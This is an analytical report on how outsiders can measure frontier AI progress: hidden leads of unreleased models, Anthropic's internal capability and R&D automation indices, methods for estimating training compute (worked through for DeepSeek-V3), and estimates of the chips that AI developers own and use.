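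A developer can reduce this problem by releasing the model with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2. Public tests then measure much of what the model can do, but not in areas where it refuses to help. Researchers commenting on *Model access for third-parties* complain that the safeguards on an earlier Fable model blocked work related to AI research. Outsiders most need to measure ability in this area if they want to know how much AI speeds up the development of new models.

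Even if the companies released every model immediately, they would still have an advantage because they can run many more copies for much longer than ordinary users can. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that the companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power for using their own models as ordinary users have. This figure is a rough guess. The ECI does not capture the advantage because it scores models, not the organisations that use them.

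### Anthropic's internal version of the ECI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Outsiders can't reproduce that evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's public code to make its own index, which METR calls the AECI. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect Anthropic's internal data to the public data, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's, and the difference between them does not measure how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones.

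The index can still show whether Anthropic's own progress has changed pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a chart on which Anthropic's models followed a straight line until Mythos Preview. The article estimates that the jump equalled between half a year and more than eight months of normal progress, and took two months. One point above the line can mean a single lucky advance or the start of a faster trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded at the time that it was too early to tell.

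METR had more data points because Anthropic showed it the scores of unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi, someone using only public models could still make a case for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. If that is right, outsiders could not have detected the acceleration when it happened, even with the best possible public data.

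The interval assumes one way of analysing the scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), other reasonable choices gave METR values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The uncertainty from the choice of analysis is therefore wider than the published interval, especially at the lower end.

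The speed-up makes a large difference to the estimate. Multiplying 15 points a year by 1.9 gives 28.5 points a year, so a six-month delay would hide a lead of about 14 points. The lowest multiple would give a hidden lead of about 8 points and the highest about 22. These figures assume that a speed-up on Anthropic's index would be equally large on Epoch AI's.

Readers cannot check METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the findings harder to verify. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

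Access also leaves some questions of interpretation open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The R&D Automation Index and its critics

Anthropic also publishes a prototype index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

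More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between what AI companies and the public know about AI development.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The rise from 1% to 26% could also overstate the pace of progress. If many tasks were just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4 in February, a small improvement could have moved them all across it.

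The share of work Claude does also differs from how much it speeds up the staff. If the 26% were a share of working hours and Claude saved all of those hours, the staff could do the same work in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be smaller, because people still supervise, or larger, because Claude also helps with the rest of the work.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's estimate of a doubling in the pace of progress has a different baseline, 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had AI help. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat personal productivity as a measure of the company's progress. When Anthropic published an earlier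 figure of fourfold productivity, Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that there was almost no public information about the survey behind it.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reads the internal evidence very differently. He cites OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks, which show that its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The models' 80% time horizon on the research tasks overall was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. On METR's coding tasks, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours. Naam also stresses that Anthropic's index shows no fully autonomous work.

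He concedes that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but his comparison is still good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how long a model can work alone on real research. A hidden lead of several ECI points may therefore help a company less than one would expect from the number.

It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Staff may give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would keep the success rate flat. His figures also end in July and come from OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic until late October. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI helping researchers, so AI could double the pace while rarely finishing a task alone.

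Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's view that there is no sign yet of faster progress with METR's report. Naam wrote in September, before METR published. Readers who trust METR's reading of the redacted data have a reason to update Naam's conclusion. The public evidence alone shows at most a modest acceleration.

### Does competition keep the gap small?

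A company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to one that sells its own. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* asks how AI companies could keep revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The reply is that they could sell existing models to more customers, show new ones privately to investors or take government money. But the essay gives only about a 10% chance that Mythos-level models will be the last that anyone can buy.

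The leading companies' public models have similar ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic would beat OpenAI in only about 53% of votes. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* mentions speculation that OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.5 without much polish, as a company under pressure might do.

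These facts show that companies have a reason to release quickly, but not how quickly they do. If all four held their models back for six months, their public models would be just as close together. Open-weight models limit waiting more. They trail the best closed models by about four months, so a company whose public model is older than that may find customers downloading something as good for free. This limits how long the company can go without releasing an improvement, but the improvement need not be its best model.

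The hidden lead can therefore be large even when competition keeps the delay short. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, the company would have to halve its delays to keep its lead the same. There has been no sign of that in the past year. Mythos took longer to reach the public than it took Anthropic to announce it, and the reasons for delay now include export controls and safety concerns as well as testing. However, there are too few models to establish a trend in delays, and the case that the lead is growing depends mainly on the acceleration METR measured using data that outsiders cannot see.

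## Estimating the training compute of an undisclosed model

Developers of closed models seldom report how much compute they used for training. Regulators want the figure because the EU's AI Act has a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and forecasters use it to judge how much of each improvement came from larger training runs. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought were above the threshold, but it could estimate a figure for only 25 of them. It judged only that the other eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were probably above the threshold. It labelled nine of its estimates high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

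### Counting operations, chips or dollars

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute counts operations directly where it can. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

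training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only these *active* parameters belong in the formula.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × rated speed × utilisation

In this section, utilisation means the share of the chips' rated speed achieved in training. Developers often do not report it, which is why Epoch AI prefers the first method. Many do not name the chips either. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI's database lists training hardware for only 38% of closed models, and Epoch AI had to infer some of those entries.

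An analyst who knows only what a training run cost can divide that cost by the hourly rental price of a chip to get chip-hours, then continue as before. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used this to estimate the model's training compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a roughly ninefold range.

When even the cost is unknown, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models with known training compute and reads off how much compute would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median over all the benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.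 For Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, it gave 4.6 times the true figure.

That test could only include models whose developers had disclosed enough to check the estimates. If closed models use compute more efficiently than disclosed ones, as DeepSeek-V2 did, the method will overestimate their compute, and the measured error of 2.2 will not include this bias. Epoch AI tried to limit this problem by comparing closed models only with relatively efficient open ones. It also declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way, because newer models reach the same scores with less compute.

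Researchers also can't use compute estimates based on benchmark scores to study how compute affects those scores, because the estimates already depend on an assumed relationship between the two. Epoch AI marks these estimates in its database so that researchers can leave them out.

### DeepSeek-V3 worked both ways

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to try both direct methods. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first method therefore gives:

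6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and well above the EU threshold.

For the hardware method, we start with the chip-hours DeepSeek reports. On 2,048 Nvidia H800s, it used 2.664 million H800-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the stage that turns the raw model into a usable assistant. The total is 2.788 million hours, or about 10 billion chip-seconds. The H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at full speed the chips would have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The two methods agree if utilisation was 33%.

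DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, for which the rated speed is about twice as high. Utilisation measured against that speed was only about 17%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a lower 8-bit speed for the H800, 1.513 × 10¹⁵, which would make utilisation 22%.

The agreement is a useful check on DeepSeek's claims. At the full 16-bit speed, 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 920,000 H800-hours, so a claim of 300,000 hours would have been impossible, even with 8-bit numbers. But the estimates would still agree if a developer understated both its tokens and its chip-hours by the same factor.

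It also works only because DeepSeek disclosed the inputs to both methods. If DeepSeek had published only the chip-hours, an analyst would have had to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI's usual range for large runs is 30–50%. Denain and Wu use 15–35% for the H800, because it has the same rated speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips.

| Assumed number format | Assumed utilisation | Estimate for V3 (10²⁴ FLOP) |
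|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 15–35% | 1.5–3.5 |
| 16-bit | 30–50% | 3.0–5.0 |
| 8-bit | 15–35% | 3.0–7.0 |
| 8-bit | 30–50% | 6.0–9.9 |

The highest estimate is nearly seven times the lowest, although all of them use the same number of chip-hours. Learning that V3 used 8-bit numbers could even have made an analyst's estimate worse. Combined with the usual assumption of 30–50% utilisation, that correct fact would have given two to three times the right answer, while wrongly assuming 16-bit numbers would have given about the right one.

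### The confidence grades

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much they rest on assumptions like these, with 90% ranges that run from a factor of 3 to a factor of 31 either way. "Confident", the grade with the narrowest range, applies if the developer reports the main figures or if the estimator has to guess only an ordinary utilisation rate. V3 meets this standard easily. "Likely" means a factor of 10 either way. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100 chip. Its developers did not report the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

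"Speculative" estimates get the widest range and depend on credible ranges for unreported quantities, such as the number of chips and the length of the run. The GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is speculative because it comes from second-hand reports. The top of its range, 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is higher than Epoch AI's estimate for any model.

These ranges are rules of thumb, whereas Epoch AI measured the error of the benchmark method. Epoch also labels the GPT-4 figure differently in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which uses a separate set of labels. There it describes the figure as "low-precision" and reserves "speculative" for models about which even less is known.

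### Where the methods break down

Both direct methods work best for *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it (post-training), according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A large error in the post-training estimate therefore had little effect on the total. Post-training took 0.2% of V3's chip-hours.

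Since then developers have greatly expanded *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Ten million H100-hours would amount to 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at 1%, a 20-fold difference.

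An attempt that the developer discards takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, since the model only has to write it. Training on an attempt takes about six more. An outsider who knew how many tokens the model had written, but not how many of them the developer had trained on, would therefore be uncertain about the compute by up to a factor of 4.

The benchmark method also fails for reasoning models such as o1. They score higher partly because they use more compute on each answer, so Epoch AI does not infer their training compute from their scores.

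It is also hard to decide what belongs in the total. Developers often train a model on *synthetic data*, meaning text that another model wrote, or *distil* a stronger model by training a weaker one to imitate it. If a teacher took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its student 1 × 10²⁵, the student's training compute could be 1 × 10²⁵ or 7 × 10²⁵, depending on whether the teacher's compute counts. Epoch AI leaves this question open. V3 is one example. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into it from its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours of post-training can't include the compute used to train R1.

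Distillation also distorts estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores, because the student's scores partly reflect the teacher's training. Outsiders often don't know that a model was distilled from another. Anthropic has said that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, a disclosure that Denain and Wu cite, but a count of MiniMax's own chip-hours would not reveal this.

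A developer may also spread a training run over several sites. The web page *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough compute. The capacity of a developer's largest data centre is therefore not an upper limit on its training runs. The total capacity of all its sites is a safer limit but a much looser one, because many of the chips are serving customers or running experiments.

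### Inferring a model's size

Counting operations requires the number of parameters, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose for their leading models. Some analysts infer it from prices, because larger models cost more to run. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and GPT-4o cost $5. GPT-4.5 was probably much larger, but not necessarily 15 times larger, because developers can choose different profit margins for different models. *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and China* relays a claim by the analyst Dylan Patel that Anthropic earns a gross margin of 80% on Claude Opus 4.8. At the model's price of $5 per million input tokens, that margin implies a cost of $1, while a 20% margin would imply a cost of $4.

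A model's response speed is another clue, but it also depends on the chips and on how many users' requests the company processes together. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of estimates from price and speed at a factor of two or more, and tries to avoid these problems by measuring how many obscure facts a model knows. A model has to store facts such as the founding year of a little-known university, because it can't work them out by reasoning. Earlier research suggests that models store only about 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should be larger.

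Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size on about 1,300 questions. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of 2. The 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 above and below each estimate. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which implies 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

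Because the scale is logarithmic, a change of five percentage points in accuracy doubles or halves the estimate. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure therefore looks much smaller than it is. This method puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters without extended thinking and Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds.

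The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a re-analysis by two researchers, found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, far below the original 90% range, which extended a factor of 3 either way. That range accounted for the scatter of the open models around the fitted line, but not for the choices that determined the line's position.

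Li replied with results for various scoring rules and sets of comparison models, which put GPT-5.5 at 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li also conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops 89 doubtful questions and the penalty for wrong answers. Its estimates above 1 trillion parameters still depend on only two open models of that size. The two critics stressed that they were not confident in their own figure either. The method gives reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 is larger than most open models, but not of how much larger it is.

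Training compute would be very uncertain even if the estimate of total parameters were correct, because factual recall tracks total parameters and the compute formula uses active ones. If GPT-5.5 had 4.7 trillion parameters, with between one in 18 (as in DeepSeek-V3) and one in 8 of them active, and was trained on 15 to 60 trillion tokens, its pre-training would have taken between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This ninefold range does not include any error in the estimate of total parameters.

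### Compute, capability and effort

Even a good estimate of training compute would not show how capable a model is. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. New reinforcement learning methods had made post-training far more productive. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI suggests that spending $2 million on post-training could now make up for cutting pre-training from $200 million to $20 million.

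OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments, while Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5. Epoch AI inferred these reasons from outside the company, and it says the exact compute figures are uncertain. But it is fairly confident in its ranking of the two models by training compute, which requires less evidence than the exact figures.

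The two usual shortcuts for estimating training compute would both have given wrong answers for GPT-5. An analyst who assumed that higher benchmark scores mean more compute would have placed it above GPT-4.5. One who extended the trend of earlier GPT models, each of which used about 100 times as much compute as the last, would have expected 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, the figure given in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Later sections discuss algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers get more capability from the same compute.

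Training compute is also a poor guide to how much effort went into a model, because it covers only the final run. Before that run, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate data and train models they never release. DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million for V3 is its chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and the company says the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments.

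Denain and Wu estimated how large this omitted part is at three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with their estimates of what the two companies' final training runs had cost. They had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
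|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are approximate. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The $5 billion figure for OpenAI relies on press reports and on the assumption that the company writes off research chips over two years. If it wrote them off over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share about 7%. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

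None of these corrections would raise the final runs' share above half, so the main finding is fairly safe for these three companies. If DeepSeek's share was also between 10% and 23%, its research compute for the period would have cost roughly $25 million to $55 million. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows its share.

A developer's spending on research compute can rise while the compute used in its final training runs falls. OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. In 2025 it also replaced GPT-4.5 with a model that probably took less compute to train, so an outsider who tracked only final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling back.

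### The closed models of 2026

The largest estimate published by a research institute is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI could estimate the Grok models partly because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, talk publicly about their hardware. A more secretive company could have done a larger run that is missing from the record.

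The available compute figures for the closed frontier models of 2026 are guesses by individuals on internet forums. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which can't be used to estimate compute. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud. It starts from the 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity that each company had in late 2025. If 300 megawatts of this went to one training run, it could power about 200,000 H100s. Running them for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed would give 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

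*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure for a run that it identifies as probably Mythos 5 and possibly GPT-5.5. The two figures may come from the same calculation, so their agreement adds little support.

The guess is plausible, but every input except the chips' rated speed is an assumption. If the same chips had run at 17% of their 8-bit speed, as DeepSeek's did for V3, they would have done about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations, hardly more than the figure for Grok 4. Assuming the run used 600 megawatts instead of 300 would double the result. Choosing between these values requires evidence about how many chips each company had and how it divided them between training, research and serving customers.

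## Estimating how much compute private companies hold

Epoch AI keeps separate datasets of chips sold, chips owned and chips used, and their totals differ widely. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about 5 million of them. Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's frontier models, was using about 1.6 million.

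A company's "stockpile" may refer to any of these counts. If a company buys 100,000 chips and stores them until its power supply is ready, they count as sold and owned but not as used. When SpaceX rented out its Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026, Anthropic gained the use of about 280,000 H100e, and SpaceX still owned them. Finished chips that Nvidia has not yet sold appear in none of the three datasets. An analyst estimating what a developer could train next month needs to know how many chips it can use now. Estimating what a company could bring into service over the next year also requires knowing what it has in storage and on order.

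### Chips sold and chips owned

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing revenue by assumed prices, so a direct count is a valuable check. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its chip total is only 2% too low, but its total computing power is about 7% too low because it undercounts Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, or assumed too high a price for Blackwell.

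The close match between Epoch AI's Hopper estimate and Nvidia's figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the estimate above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which returned the total to almost what it had been. Amazon's chips were a harder test. Epoch AI had inferred a total of about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from one group of data centres, and it cut this to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes.

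Working out who bought the chips takes more guesswork. Nvidia says only that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Epoch AI combines such estimates, converts them to shares of data-centre revenue and compares the result with each company's capital spending. It raised its estimate of Meta's share from 11% in 2024 to about 13% in 2025. At 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's investment in 2025 than in 2024, which Epoch AI considered unlikely while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI capacity. For the cloud company Oracle, Epoch AI had only one firm's estimate for 2024 and Oracle's own remarks about its spending.

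Epoch AI counts rented chips as the property of the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips in its dataset. It has also assigned all TPUs, Google's custom chips, to Google, but that assumption is no longer safe. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, delivered them "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google" in its third quarter of 2026, its chief executive said in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter at 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's. Assigning 25% of them to the wrong company would be an error of 500,000 H100e.

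Comparing two owners' error ranges can also mislead. Suppose Nvidia sold between 10 and 16 million H100e, of which company A bought 20% and company B 15%. A then has 2.0 to 3.2 million and B has 1.5 to 2.4 million. The ranges overlap, but A has a third more than B whatever the total. Epoch AI warns against taking such an overlap as a sign that B could be ahead.

### Chips delivered but not yet running

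Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The chips still have to reach a data centre and be installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Epoch AI assumes a total delay of between half a quarter and two quarters between sale and operation. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, but only 12 million if it was two, a difference of more than twice OpenAI's fleet.

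Assuming a single typical delay for every chip can also give the wrong answer, because some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start work immediately. If total sales grew from 6.7 million to 20 million over that year, about 11.1 million chips would be running. An analyst who applied the typical delay of one year to every chip would count only 6.7 million. New chip generations can also bring further delays. In early 2025, overheating racks held up many Blackwell installations for months after the cloud companies had received the servers.

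### Chips that AI developers can use

Epoch AI's users dataset covers five developers. It counts a chip as used if the chip is running in a data centre and available to the developer, even if it is sometimes idle.

| Developer | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and a guess at DeepMind's share |
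| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A memo by OpenAI, and Amazon's data centres |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and a guess at the labs' share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX's filings and satellite images |

The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100e. If the delay was one quarter, that was 38% of the 16 million that were running. The rest served smaller AI companies, other kinds of AI model and the parent companies' own products.

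These other products are the main reason for the wide ranges for DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI starts from the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 3.42 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research take up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

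0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

This gives DeepMind about 1.6 million H100e. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training uses about 40% of all Google's compute. That would be 80% of the non-cloud half, leaving only a fifth of that half for running Gemini for consumers, search, advertising and everything else. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement.

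Meta uses many of its chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes these systems. This does not show that most of its AI chips went to the core business, because some of that spending could have been unrelated to AI. For example, if 70% of all capital spending was on AI and 51% was on the core business, the 51% could consist of the 30% unrelated to AI and 21% for recommender systems, which would be only 30% of the AI spending. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's frontier developers had between 33% and 80% of the company's running chips, a range it calls "vibe-sy".

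More accurate sales data would therefore do little to narrow these two estimates. The 90% range for Google's whole fleet spans a factor of 1.4, compared with about 2 for DeepMind's share.

### OpenAI's compute from its power and its bills

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies to have disclosed its capacity over time in units of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It gave 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. To convert the last figure to a number of chips, Epoch AI first has to decide whether OpenAI meant *IT power*, which is the electricity drawn by computing equipment alone, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other building loads.

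Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's figure refers to IT power. If it refers to facility power instead, only about 1,100 to 1,700 megawatts (MW) was available for computing. Epoch AI also allows for rounding of up to 50 MW either way and for some error in the figure itself. Its median estimate is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% range of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

The number of H100e that this power can run depends on the chips:

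| | H100 | GB200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip, with its share of other equipment | 1,453 watts | 2,090 watts |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.53 |
| H100e per MW | 688 | 1,211 |
| H100e if all 1,950 MW ran this chip | 1.34 million | 2.36 million |

OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix for that period, excluding chips made for China. The deployment delay matters because Nvidia started selling Blackwell around the end of 2024. If installation took two quarters, more of OpenAI's 2025 additions were Hopper chips, which provide less compute for the same power. Drawing all these inputs at random gives a median of 1.74 million H100e and a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

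The interval assumes that OpenAI received the same mix of chips as Nvidia's average customer. If the cloud companies gave such a large customer their newest chips first, the true figure would be higher. It would lie above the interval if the whole fleet were GB200s.

Epoch AI's other method starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. At $1.50 an hour, for example, one H100e costs about $13,100 a year, so the 2025 bill would have paid for an average of 1.24 million H100e over the year. OpenAI was adding chips all year, so it had more than that in December. Epoch AI estimates the rate of spending at the end of the year from the two annual totals and divides it by a range of prices, which gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

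The two medians differ by only 6%, which is good evidence that the estimate is roughly right, though the methods may not be fully independent. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI meant IT power partly because the other reading gives a surprisingly low figure of just over 1 million H100e. If that figure seemed low because of what OpenAI was spending, the spending data had already influenced the power estimate.

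For the end of 2024, the power method gives 384,000 H100e (276,000 to 485,000) and the spending method gives 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000). Both methods are weaker for that date. A 50 MW rounding error in the power method is about 8% of 0.6 GW but less than 3% of 1.9 GW, and the spending method needs an assumption about how quickly spending was rising at the turn of the year. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because OpenAI disclosed a power figure for that date.

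The intervals overlap, but the two methods give very different growth rates. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold during 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. Extending these rates for another year gives 7.9 million H100e by the power method and 5.3 million by the spending method.

Neither method is likely to cover the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could increase OpenAI's fleet by up to about 25%, which would bring it to nearly 2.2 million H100e. Whether to include them depends on the purpose of the estimate. They are relevant to measuring how widely people use OpenAI's models, but OpenAI can't switch them to research.

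### Anthropic's power and its bills disagree

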